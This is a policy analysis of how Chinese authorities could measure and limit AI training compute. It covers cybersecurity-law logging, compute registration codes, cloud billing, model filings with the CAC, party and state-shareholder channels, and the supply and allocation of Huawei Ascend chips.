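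China's Cybersecurity Law adds further duties. Amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026 raised the fines for violations, according to the Library of Congress's *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026). Article numbers below are from CSET's English translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026).

Article 26 requires companies to check a customer's true identity before providing network access, domain names, phone lines, publishing services or messaging. It does not mention renting a processor. But a customer who rents a server nearly always gets a network connection with it, so the provider should have a verified name. That name may be that of a reseller or an affiliate, and the article does not require the provider to find out who is behind it.

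Under Article 23, network operators must log the operation of their networks and any security incidents, and keep the logs for at least six months. The law counts the owner of a network as an operator, so this duty applies to private clusters as well as clouds. Operators don't have to record what each chip was doing. Six months is also short for an investigation into training. If a developer trained a model for five months and released it three months later, the operator could lawfully have deleted the logs from the first two months of training by the time of release.

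Article 30 obliges operators to help the police and the security services protect national security and investigate crimes. Using it is probably the quickest way for the government to get a particular customer's records. It is better suited to investigating one company than to collecting monthly reports on all of them.

The planners and the internet regulator have a weaker claim to the same data. Article 32 forbids the authorities from using information gathered in cybersecurity work for any other purpose. Whether a limit on AI training would count as cybersecurity is debatable. The new Article 20 adds AI risk monitoring and "security supervision" to the law, which would help an official argue that it does. The article also promises state support for building computing power. Beijing could settle the matter with a new rule, and would probably want one anyway if it agreed a limit with Washington.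 The existing duties cover networks in mainland China, so a new rule would also have to deal with machines that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Identification codes for computing power

MIIT is building a separate system for finding machines to rent. Under its 2025 interconnection plan, each pool of computing resources gets a code that records its owner, industry, location, type and specification. CAICT compares the code to a web address, because a customer's software can use it to look up suitable machines and find a route to them. Officials could also use the codes to look up who owns a pool and where it is.

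One national node issues the codes, and regional and industry nodes use them to list machines and match them with customers. In March 2026 the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization invited organisations to apply to run the industry nodes. The company building a node needed registered capital of at least 50 million yuan, and the operator needed a telecom licence unless it was a public institution. MIIT makes the final choice.

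Joining appears voluntary for private clusters. The plan covers only "public" computing power, and the Shanghai notice neither orders anyone to register machines nor sets a penalty for staying out. Shanghai's call for partners in June offered possible funding to those who joined. Customers with a definite need for computing and a plan for using it could also apply. However, CAICT writes that the city also uses strict supervision of operating safety to bring computing centres into the system, so some owners may find it hard to refuse.

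By April 2026 the national platform had gathered more than 100 EFLOPS under these codes. That would be only about 5 percent of the official March total for AI compute, and some of it may be ordinary computing. In Sichuan, China Mobile has connected 540 PFLOPS, roughly equal to 550 H100s, and the platform can track how much of it is in use. About ten customers had ordered machines there online. MIIT's automated monitoring system may cover some clusters that have no code. But as far as the published rules show, a developer that neither rents out machines nor wants to rent any can ignore the codes.

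### Bills as a meter

A customer's bill is the best existing measure of what they use. CAICT distinguishes three ways of charging, some of which would be much more useful than others to an official looking for large training runs.

| Service | What the customer pays for | What the bill would show an official |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre space | Racks, floor space and bandwidth | The size of the installation, but not the chips or how busy they are |
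| Cloud machines | A type of machine, by the hour | The kind and number of chips, and how long the customer had them |
| AI computing services | Card-hours, finished jobs or tokens | Chip time, or in some cases the job itself |

MIIT's interconnection plan encourages companies to sell computing by the card-hour (one chip for one hour), including for training large models. Wider use of this unit would make a cap on computing easier to enforce.

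On the assumptions used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100 card-hours. Even if the chips ran at their full 16-bit speed the whole time, it would take 28 million. An official who knew each customer's total could ignore everyone who had rented fewer than 28 million H100 card-hours. The H100 is twice as fast at 8-bit precision, so the threshold would fall to 14 million for customers who train that way. Very few customers would exceed either threshold.

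Officials would have to add up a developer's bills from every provider. A developer could rent 10 million card-hours each from Alibaba, Huawei and China Telecom, and no single bill would look suspicious. Moving data between the three clouds would make one large run slow and awkward, but the developer could do one stage of the training at each. Officials would also need to include the bills of the developer's affiliates, which is harder than adding up one company's.

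The cloud companies' own use of computing is a bigger gap. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei all develop large models and rent out machines. They presumably keep internal accounts of how much computing each team uses, but no outside customer has a copy or any reason to dispute a wrong figure.

Some billing records would distinguish training from inference. Hubei's platform lets a customer submit a training job and then picks the machines, so the operator knows what kind of job it is. A customer who pays by the token is using a model that someone has already trained. The NDA's national figure for token use gives China a rough running count of inference. It reached 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, up from 100 billion in early 2024. There is no comparable public figure for training.

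The bill for an ordinary cloud rental doesn't show what the customer is running. Long, steady use of thousands of chips suggests training, as Heim and colleagues argued, but a busy chatbot can keep chips occupied too. Internet traffic might help distinguish them, because chips training a model exchange most of their data inside the building, while a chatbot has to answer users outside it. A large cluster with high power use and little outside traffic is therefore a plausible training site, although it could also be processing a company's own documents.

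Under the current rules, officials can obtain a customer's name and contract, and some information about its traffic. None of the national rules described here requires providers to report each customer's chip-hours or declare which jobs are training. Xiamen's specification comes close for public machines in that city. Extending it nationally to the largest clouds and carriers would not require much new technology, because they already need the figures to bill customers.

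### The B300s on China Telecom's network

In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's restricted B300 chips through monitoring systems linked to China Telecom's network, according to Liu in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network*. *Tiltott Nvidia chipeket találtak Kínában* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) explains that the owner had left Nvidia's DCGM Exporter, a tool that publishes readings from each chip, open to the internet without a password.

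The finding does not show that the Chinese government knew about the chips, even though it owns the carrier. China Telecom sells internet connections, rents out space in its data centres and runs its own cloud, so the chips could belong to the carrier, to a tenant in one of its buildings, or to a customer elsewhere who only buys a connection. Lava could not establish where they physically are, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. If they belong to a customer, China Telecom may not know what the machines contain. Even if a local branch bought them, it might not have told a ministry.

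The chips would also be easy to overlook. Thirty-two B300s fill four eight-chip servers, which together draw about 56 kilowatts, less than a quarter of the power at which a site has to register with MIIT.

If officials wanted to find these chips, the police could start by asking China Telecom who uses the connection. Under the identity rules, the company should have a verified name. If the name belonged to a reseller, the police would have to ask the reseller for its customer, and so on until they reached someone who could tell them where the servers were. None of the published accounts mentions a Chinese agency making such a request.

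The way Lava found the chips also shows that metering would need little new equipment. DCGM Exporter can report how busy each chip is and how much power it draws, and data centres already use it to maintain their machines. A regulator could require large providers to submit the same readings with each customer's name. It would then have to make sure that providers had not left out any servers.

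## Model filings, party committees and state shareholdings

A developer that trains on its own chips has no cloud provider or landlord whose records officials could read. But it has to deal with the CAC if it wants to offer the finished model to the Chinese public.

### Who has to file

The Interim Measures on generative AI, which the CAC and six other bodies issued in 2023, require a filing for services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, writes in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that the phrase is vague, but that regulators apply it to ordinary chatbots and image generators, and perhaps to some products meant only for business customers. Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers who guide companies through the filing process.

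A company may have to complete two procedures. The older one, the algorithm filing, began in 2022 with recommendation algorithms and is largely a formality. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in the algorithm register by November 2025. The newer procedure, the large model filing, is much harder, because officials test the model themselves. A company whose product only calls a model that someone else has filed can register the product with its local regulator instead.

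By 31 October 2026, companies had completed 1,245 large model filings and 955 of these simpler registrations, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). There were 748 filings at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Companies therefore completed about 50 filings a month in 2026, up from 37 a month the year before. CAICT thinks that training a large model from scratch takes a centre with 10,000 high-end chips, so few of the 1,245 services can use a large model that the company trained from scratch, and an official interested in frontier training could ignore most of the list.

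Experts disagree about whether filing amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes two of them. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang wrote that many firms only have to register their security assessments, while the policy analyst Matt Sheehan wrote that regulators withhold acceptance until a model satisfies them. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan, at least for public chatbots. A company can't formally fail, but it may have to retrain and resubmit its model several times before launching it. The CAC could therefore block the public release of a model whose training exceeded a compute limit, if it knew how much compute the company had used.

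### What companies submit

A company first gets the filing form from its provincial regulator, according to the Guangzhou city government's guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. It then tests its own model and submits a security assessment, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives officials two kinds of test account, one with its extra content filters on and one without them. The provincial regulator checks the documents and tests the model, and the national regulator then reviews both.

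The security assessment is mostly about content. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to infringing copyright. Under its suggested method, the company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31. At least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be free of these risks.

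The standard also bars a company from training on a source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". The company must keep records of the data it collects itself and contracts for the data it buys. An assessor checking self-collected data can pick 1,000 items and look for a timestamp and a source for each. China thus has a working procedure for auditing one input to AI training. The standard's requirements for data, models and safety measures include nothing comparable for chips.

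### The missing hardware question

An earlier version did mention hardware. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, required a company to assess the supply chain security of the chips and computing power it used for training and inference. The company had to include the result and supporting evidence in the report it filed. If it did the assessment in-house, people in at least three roles had to sign off, including its legal representative.

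That clause could have given the CAC some useful information, since a company dependent on smuggled H100s would have struggled to show that its supply was secure. But the assessment was supposed to focus on whether supply was continuous and stable, so a company could have answered by describing its suppliers and spare stock without giving a total number of chips or the length of any training run.

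Guangzhou's list of filing materials doesn't mention hardware either, although it is only a summary and has broad headings such as "basic information". The national form may be more specific. A form that Peking University uses for its own AI projects, *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), shows how little space the relevant questions would take:

| Subject | What the project leader enters | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
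| Chips | Number and maker | Model of chip and hours of use |
| Rented machines | The provider's name and type of ownership | The bill |
| Location | Province, or country if abroad | The building |
| Base model | Name, origin and filing number, if any | The compute used to train it |
| Training data | Amount of each type, with text in tokens | How many times the model saw the data |

"1,000 Nvidia chips" could mean H20s or B300s, and the B300s would be about 17 times as powerful for training. An official would also need the hours to tell a week's experiment from a five-month run.

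The data entry offers another way to estimate the size of a run. A common rule of thumb is:

operations = 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, or about an eighth of 10^26. If a filing gave both numbers, the CAC could estimate the compute without asking about chips. The estimate would be too low if the developer had repeated the data, and it would leave out failed experiments and most of the later training by trial and error.

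Peking University's form also covers projects still in development and models that only the researchers use, most of which the national regime exempts. If a university can ask its professors about this work, the CAC could ask a dozen leading developers the same questions, but it would probably need a new rule to make them answer.

### What filing leaves out

The largest gap is internal use. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* do not apply to companies or research institutions that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) describes their scope the same way. ByteDance could therefore train a model larger than any it has released and use it to write software without having to file anything. The exemption also covers services that a Chinese company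 offers only to customers abroad.

Some models never reach the public. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr counted about 305 Chinese models, fewer than half of which had been filed. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305, and Bit Wise points out that these institutions may never have meant to put their models online.

Filing also comes too late to prevent a training run. The company needs a working model before it can open test accounts, so the CAC sees the model after the company has used the compute. A large run can take months, during which the filing system would give officials no sign of it. A company might still decide not to train an oversized model if it expected the CAC to reject it, but that threat would be much weaker against a company that wanted the model only for internal use.

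The rules are less clear about companies that release only a model's weights, the trained parameters that others can download and run. The 2025 standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive or programmable interface "etc.", and a download is neither. The developer could reasonably argue that the duty to file falls on whoever puts the model online for the Chinese public. That company would have to file, but it might know nothing about the original training. The gap is smaller in practice because Chinese developers that publish weights often run a public chatbot too.

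Later training is also hard to track. Under the standard, companies should reassess a model after important updates, and the Interim Measures require them to report changes to a filing. Yet the Cyberspace Administration of China recorded only one changed filing in September and October 2026, against 133 new ones. Companies may be filing new versions as new services. If they aren't, the register is missing a lot of retraining, since developers update their models much more often than that.

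*AI Model Registries* (2024) concluded that existing registries gave governments too little insight into the compute behind frontier models. The newer Chinese standard has not solved this problem. The CAC could partly solve it by requiring companies to report total training operations and provide evidence, but the reports would still cover only models that companies choose to release.

### Party committees

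Besides filings, the Chinese state can draw on party organisations inside companies. Under the Communist Party's constitution, any workplace with three or more full party members should set up a party organisation. The Company Law requires companies to provide the conditions for that organisation's activities. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all have party committees. Much less is public about party organisations at the younger model developers.

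ByteDance's party committee suggests that the party has wanted such committees to oversee content. Its longtime secretary, Zhang Fuping, was also a vice-president and editor-in-chief of the company. In April 2018, after regulators closed one of ByteDance's apps for vulgar content, the founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology in which he promised to strengthen party-building. Because the episode was about what users could read and watch, it is weak evidence that the committee collects figures on servers.

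A party committee has more formal power in a state-owned company than in a private one. In a state-owned company it discusses major decisions before the board makes them, while in a private company its official role is to promote party policy and see that the company obeys the law. The government should therefore find it easier to learn about a large purchase through party channels at China Telecom or China Mobile than at Alibaba, although Alibaba is more likely to be training a frontier model.

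Some officials work with companies more directly. In 2019 the city of Hangzhou announced that it would assign officials to 100 local companies, including Alibaba, as "government affairs representatives". The city said they would pass on information and solve problems for the companies. A representative who helps a company get land and electricity would naturally hear about a large new cluster.

### State shareholders

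The state also buys small stakes that give it a say in how a company is run. Chinese officials call them special management shares, and foreign investors often call them golden shares. In April 2021 a company part-owned by a CAC-backed fund took 1 percent of Beijing ByteDance Technology, a subsidiary that holds licences for the group's Chinese apps. Reuters reported that this gave the state one of three board seats, which went to Wu Shugang, an official with a background in internet propaganda. ByteDance said the stake did not affect its business outside China.

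In January 2023 the Financial Times reported that a CAC-linked investor had taken 1 percent of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou, and that officials were discussing a similar stake in a Tencent subsidiary. The rights attached to such stakes vary. Weibo, the social media company, disclosed in filings to American investors that the state shareholder in one of its subsidiaries could appoint a director and veto certain content decisions.

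A director can ask for board papers, which might well show a large order for servers. But this right covers only the subsidiary in which the state holds the share. If a different affiliate buys the chips, the director has no automatic right to see that affiliate's accounts. The state chose subsidiaries that run media and apps because it wanted influence over content, and those subsidiaries may not own the training clusters.

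State investment funds may learn more about compute, because investors normally examine a company's costs and contracts before investing. Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large models, raised more than 1 billion yuan in March 2025 from investors that included Hangzhou state funds, and another 500 million yuan from a state-owned group in Zhuhai. A careful investor would have asked where Zhipu got its computing power and how long the contracts lasted. The answers would have gone to city investment companies, whose job is to earn a return and attract business to their cities. Nothing public shows that they pass such details to MIIT or the CAC.

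### Meetings, travel limits and private requests

China's leaders can also question founders in person. On 17 February 2025 Xi Jinping held a televised meeting with private entrepreneurs, including Alibaba's Jack Ma, Tencent's Pony Ma, Huawei's Ren Zhengfei and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng. Two months later he visited a centre for large model start-ups in Shanghai. A founder short of compute would have had an obvious reason to mention it, but the official accounts of both events are about encouragement and self-reliance and give no figures for anyone's chips.

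Travel restrictions give the state another way to learn about AI companies. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and tell officials on their return what they had done and whom they had met. The authorities reportedly feared that travellers might reveal secrets about Chinese AI or that Washington might detain them. No published rule set out who had to report, so companies learned of the policy from officials.

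These reports would help the security services track people and foreign contacts. They would reveal anything about computing power only by accident, for instance if an executive had gone abroad to negotiate a data centre lease.

Officials come closest to asking about compute when they summon companies to discuss chips, as they did in the 2025 meetings about Chinese processors and when they asked about H200 purchases. In both cases they got specific answers from the key companies without first publishing a rule.

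### Whether private answers could replace a register

Because of these contacts, gaps in the formal records may matter less, since Beijing could ask companies how many chips they have. Only a dozen or so Chinese companies can train a model near the frontier, and all depend on the government's goodwill. For this to work, the question must reach the company's leaders, they must know the number and answer truthfully, and the answer must get to the agency that needs it.

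A company's leaders should know roughly how much compute it has, because compute is one of a model developer's largest costs and engineers have to reserve chips before they start a big run. Zhipu, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, reports its spending on computing services to shareholders. It is less certain that leaders know the total at a sprawling company with many affiliates and rented machines. China Telecom's headquarters may not know about the four B300 servers on its network. An error of that size wouldn't matter for a cap on frontier training, since a company's leaders can hardly overlook its largest cluster.

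A senior official could also get the question to the right person fairly easily. The party committee is a less obvious route, because its secretary may run government relations or personnel and have no access to the system that schedules the chips. An engineer who is a party member could know much more, but would have to be willing to report on their employer.

Getting truthful answers is harder. Owning smuggled chips is probably legal in China, and some local approvals have openly named restricted chips, so a company might privately admit to having them. But the US government could act against the company's suppliers if the answer leaked, and since the port inspections began, the company has also had to worry about Chinese customs. A company asking for H200s also has a reason to understate what it already owns.

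Large Chinese companies sometimes mislead regulators. When the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan in July 2022 for violating data laws, it accused Didi of pretending to comply with its demands while evading supervision. That case was about personal data, and the size of the fine will have made other companies more careful. But Didi allegedly did this while under close scrutiny and with strong reasons to keep officials happy. The CAC had to investigate to establish what Didi was doing, which officials don't do in a friendly conversation about chips.

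The last step is sharing the answer with another agency. China's ministries have long kept data to themselves, a problem Chinese officials call "information islands". The State Council has tried to solve it with rules, most recently the Regulations on Government Data Sharing, in force since August 2025. These still let departments classify some data as shareable only under certain conditions, and some as not shareable. The revised law on state secrets, in force since May 2024, also requires officials to protect "work secrets", which are sensitive information below the level of a state secret.

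The CAC is also the office of a party commission on cybersecurity, so it is better placed than most agencies to receive what the party learns. MIIT and the NDA, which count the chips, have no such party role. If the security services knew about a secret cluster, they might have good reasons not to tell MIIT or the NDA.

Better sharing between government bodies would also change what companies are willing to admit. A developer might tell a trusted official in Hangzhou about 5,000 smuggled B300s if it expected the information to stay there, but it would be much less likely to do so if the official had to send the number to the customs service. Beijing could promise not to punish companies for their answers, as an agency running a survey might, but companies would find it hard to rely on a private promise if policy changed.

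## Huawei Ascend supply and who decides where it goes

Officials who doubt what a developer tells them about its Chinese-made chips can ask the supplier. Huawei's Ascend chips provide most domestic AI compute, and since late 2025 several news reports have said the government helps decide which chip companies get scarce factory capacity.

### Why domestic chips are easier to count

Domestic chips pass through a few large companies that do business openly in China, whereas a smuggled chip may pass through a shell company, a repacking warehouse and several brokers, all with reasons to hide it. About ten Chinese firms design AI chips in significant quantity, and fewer can manufacture them. Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* names SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, along with its rival Hua Hong and several Huawei-linked firms that are preparing to make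 advanced chips. Huawei's Chinese suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor, are CXMT and the smaller XMC.

With so few suppliers, officials could check one company's figures against another's. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) will be enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in 2026. Each chip needs four stacks of HBM. If Huawei reported making only 150,000 chips, the memory makers' records would show about 360,000 more stacks than those chips needed. Officials couldn't check smuggled Nvidia chips this way, because nobody has comparable records for them.

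The government can also track chip sales through company records. Biren, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads are listed, so they have to publish accounts. Huawei is not listed, but it depends on the government for access to factories and could hardly refuse if the government asked for its delivery list.

The maker also stays involved with the newest machines after the sale. In July 2026 Huawei showed a working Ascend 950 "supernode" at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It links 1,024 chips to work like one computer, and Huawei rates it at 1 EFLOPS at 8-bit precision, about the same as 500 H100s (杨, 2026, *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场*). Supernodes can cost more than 100 million yuan, and one faulty chip can stop the whole machine. The chief technology officer of MetaX, which sells a rival system, told 杨 that makers therefore have to monitor every chip and restore jobs after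 a failure. Even without this monitoring, a supernode would be hard to hide, because it can draw about 400 kilowatts and a site has to register with MIIT at 250.

The state's ability to use all this to find Ascend chips is an inference, because no published rule requires Huawei to give MIIT its customer list, and the monitoring data may never leave the customer's building. Some of the parts are harder to trace than the finished chips. Epoch AI writes that Huawei got about $500 million worth of processor wafers from Taiwan's TSMC in 2024 through a shell company, and that about a third of its 2026 chips will use foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. An official who relied only on Chinese suppliers' records would miss those chips, although Huawei's own sales records should include them.

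New American rules that took effect on 19 November 2026 may make China's domestic chips easier to count. They also restrict foreign manufacturing and packaging for Chinese chip designers. Biren has since said it has replaced the affected parts and services with domestic or in-house ones, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* (2026).

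### How many chips Huawei makes

Huawei has published its chips' specifications and launch dates, but outsiders have to estimate its output. Epoch AI's median estimates are 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and 1.5 million in 2026. The table breaks down the 2026 figure by chip type and uses the chips' rated speeds to convert it into total computing power.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
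|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Cheaper, slower memory instead of HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The 950PR figure matches Huawei's plan, as two people described it to Reuters (2026). The weakest part of the estimate is the smuggled memory, because Epoch AI inferred it from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

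Other evidence suggests a lower total. In 2025 Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). At two dies per chip, that would be up to 800,000 chips, about half of Epoch AI's figure. Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. If it sells 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 per chip. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT sells for about $20,000, so the other chips would have to average less than $5,000 each. Either Huawei charges less than Epoch AI assumes, or it will sell fewer chips in 2026 than it makes. It may also keep some for its own cloud.

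Market share figures are even less reliable. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) puts Chinese makers at 41 percent of China's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025 and Nvidia at 55 percent, but gives no source. These numbers are plausible, since Nikkei Asia cites a Bernstein Research estimate of 23 percent for Huawei and 66 percent for Nvidia in 2024. By June 2026, Huawei and other local companies had overtaken Nvidia in China, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) gives a projection of about 60 percent for Huawei alone by the end of the year. These figures probably leave out most smuggled chips, so Nvidia's share of the chips running in China is likely higher than its share of sales.

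### Yields, memory and speed

SMIC cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it makes Ascend chips with older equipment and has to throw many of them away. A simple model of the share that work, called the yield, is:

yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area of the die)

A larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In Epoch AI's example, 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect rate, 18 percent of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 35 percent of the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies. Since more of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, Huawei would get more than three times as many working dies from each wafer. SMIC's actual yields are not public. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of manufacturing to the finished package, compared with about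 three months for similar chips at TSMC. Decisions about factory capacity would therefore take most of a year to affect the number of finished chips.

Memory is the tighter limit for now. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, not much more than in 2026. It could make more chips by using slower memory, as it has done with the 950PR.

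Each chip is also much weaker than Nvidia's best. The Ascend 950 is about half as fast as an H100 at 8-bit precision, and Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times as fast as the 950 at 4-bit precision. The gap is probably wider in practice, because Huawei's CANN software is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek reportedly failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers.

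Huawei says the next generation, the Ascend 960, will be about twice as powerful. It has brought the training version forward by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027 (Открытые системы, *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов*, 2026). At the same event, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

### Who gets the chips

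The best evidence of state allocation concerns factory capacity. *America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025) reports that the government had begun to intervene in how SMIC's output was distributed and was trying to give Huawei priority. Two people told Nikkei Asia that central and local governments help determine how much capacity each chip designer gets. Huawei has the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the server maker Sugon. The accounts agree, but both rely on unnamed sources and neither identifies the agency in charge, though the NDRC and MIIT are the obvious candidates.

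There is much less evidence that the state decides who gets the finished chips. Private companies had been reluctant to buy the 910C in large quantities. Then Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent ordered hundreds of thousands of 950PRs, and the price rose by 20 percent within weeks, according to The Information. Reuters reported that cloud companies and chip-rental firms were also trying to place orders in April 2026. This looks more like customers competing for scarce chips than a government quota, although officials could still be privately telling Huawei whom to serve first.

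Huawei presumably has its own priorities as well. It wants developers to write software for Ascend chips, and Epoch AI notes that Huawei has set aside tens of thousands of the chips for that purpose. It would also want to please DeepSeek, since a leading model that runs well on Ascend makes the chips easier to sell. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, which is half of Epoch AI's estimate of the 950DT supply for 2026. It is not known whether Huawei or the government decided that DeepSeek could have so many.

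Two other policies affect demand for Ascend chips more than their allocation, and neither guarantees that a buyer will receive any. The ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres means those sites can use only domestic ones. Local governments have also offered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent help with power costs, which rose after Beijing restricted Nvidia's chips, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025).

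### Tying Nvidia approvals to domestic purchases

Beijing can also influence purchases by attaching conditions to Nvidia imports. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites reports that officials have sometimes approved foreign chips only if the buyer also bought a minimum quantity of domestic ones, under a "70:30" ratio. The paper does not explain whether the ratio applies to units, money or computing power, and no official text of the rule is public.

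Such a rule would be hard to apply during a shortage. In September 2026 MIIT asked ByteDance, Alibaba and others to submit their plans for buying Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, and ByteDance wanted about a million, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China weighs allowing ByteDance and Alibaba to buy new Nvidia chips* (2026). If 70 percent of its chips had to be Chinese, ByteDance would need more than 2.3 million Chinese chips to match that order, well above Huawei's entire output for the year. If the required share were 30 percent, it would need about 430,000. ByteDance wanted the Nvidia cards because Huawei and other domestic suppliers could not meet its needs, so a strict quota would in practice block the imports.

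The condition could still be useful for counting, because MIIT would need each buyer's figures for domestic and foreign purchases to enforce it. MIIT could then compare the domestic figures with Huawei's deliveries.

### When domestic chips become the majority

As Huawei makes more chips, the domestic share of China's compute should rise. How fast it rises depends on how many chips smugglers bring in.

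ChinaTalk's median estimates for AI chips in China in early 2026 were 904,000 H100-equivalents of domestic chips, 460,000 of legal imports and 452,000 of smuggled chips. By those estimates, domestic chips made up just under half of the total. Epoch AI expects Huawei to add 880,000 in 2026 and assumes Huawei makes 80 percent of domestic AI compute, so all Chinese makers together would add about 1.1 million. The H200s that ByteDance and Tencent received add 20,000 to legal imports.

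The figure for new smuggling is the hardest to choose. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 312,000, so the table uses 300,000 as a middle value, with alternatives of 100,000 and 1 million. It also includes two higher figures for chips already smuggled, Epoch AI's median and the top of ChinaTalk's range. "Countable" chips here are domestic chips and legal imports, since both should have left a record with a Chinese seller or customs.

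| Smuggled by early 2026 | Smuggled during 2026 | Domestic share, end of 2026 | Countable share, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 452,000 | 100,000 | 66% | 82% |
| 452,000 | 300,000 | 62% | 77% |
| 452,000 | 1 million | 51% | 63% |
| 660,000 | 300,000 | 58% | 72% |
| 1.3 million | 300,000 | 49% | 61% |

By ChinaTalk's median estimate, domestic chips became the majority very early in 2026. By Epoch AI's median estimate, they probably did so around the middle of the year, because Huawei planned to ship most of its 950PRs in the second half. If smugglers had already brought in 1.3 million H100-equivalents, domestic chips would become the majority in early 2027.

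The official total gives some support to these additions. It grew by the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in the first nine months of 2026, and the second row of the table implies 1.07 million for the same period. The match may be partly coincidence, because it is unclear what the official total covers.

The size of the domestic majority also depends on how well the chips work. If Chinese chips deliver only 70 percent of their rated speed relative to Nvidia's, the 62 percent in the second row falls to 53 percent. Adding the roughly 1 million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies use abroad would lower the unadjusted 62 percent to 47 percent.

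Even with a domestic majority, Beijing could have more chips left to find. In the second row, the smuggled stock grows from 452,000 to 752,000 during the year, while the countable share rises only from 75 to 77 percent. Letting in the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong would reduce the domestic share to 52 percent but raise the countable share to 80 percent, because customs would have a record of them. Beijing can therefore keep track of approved Nvidia imports nearly as well as Ascends.

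### Allocation as a way to limit training

Beijing could limit a developer's training without reading its job logs, by telling Huawei to refuse or delay some of the developer's chip orders. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 18 days at 40 percent of their rated 8-bit speed. With fewer than about 8,000 chips, the same run would take more than a year.

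This works best while chips are scarce. Tencent's cloud chief, Tang Daosheng, told China Securities Journal in June 2026 that no chipmaker had enough capacity to meet demand. A developer that lost its place in Huawei's queue would have trouble finding another supplier. By September, Chinese chipmakers had raised prices by as much as 50 percent as memory costs increased, according to the Russian technology site CNews.

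Some developers would be less vulnerable to limits on Huawei's sales. Alibaba designs its own chips through T-Head, so the government would also have to restrict T-Head's factory capacity. Because turning a wafer into a finished chip takes eight months, Alibaba could keep receiving chips for much of a year after such an order. Limits on new supply also wouldn't affect chips that developers already have, so a company with 20,000 H100s could keep training large models even if Huawei never sold it anything.

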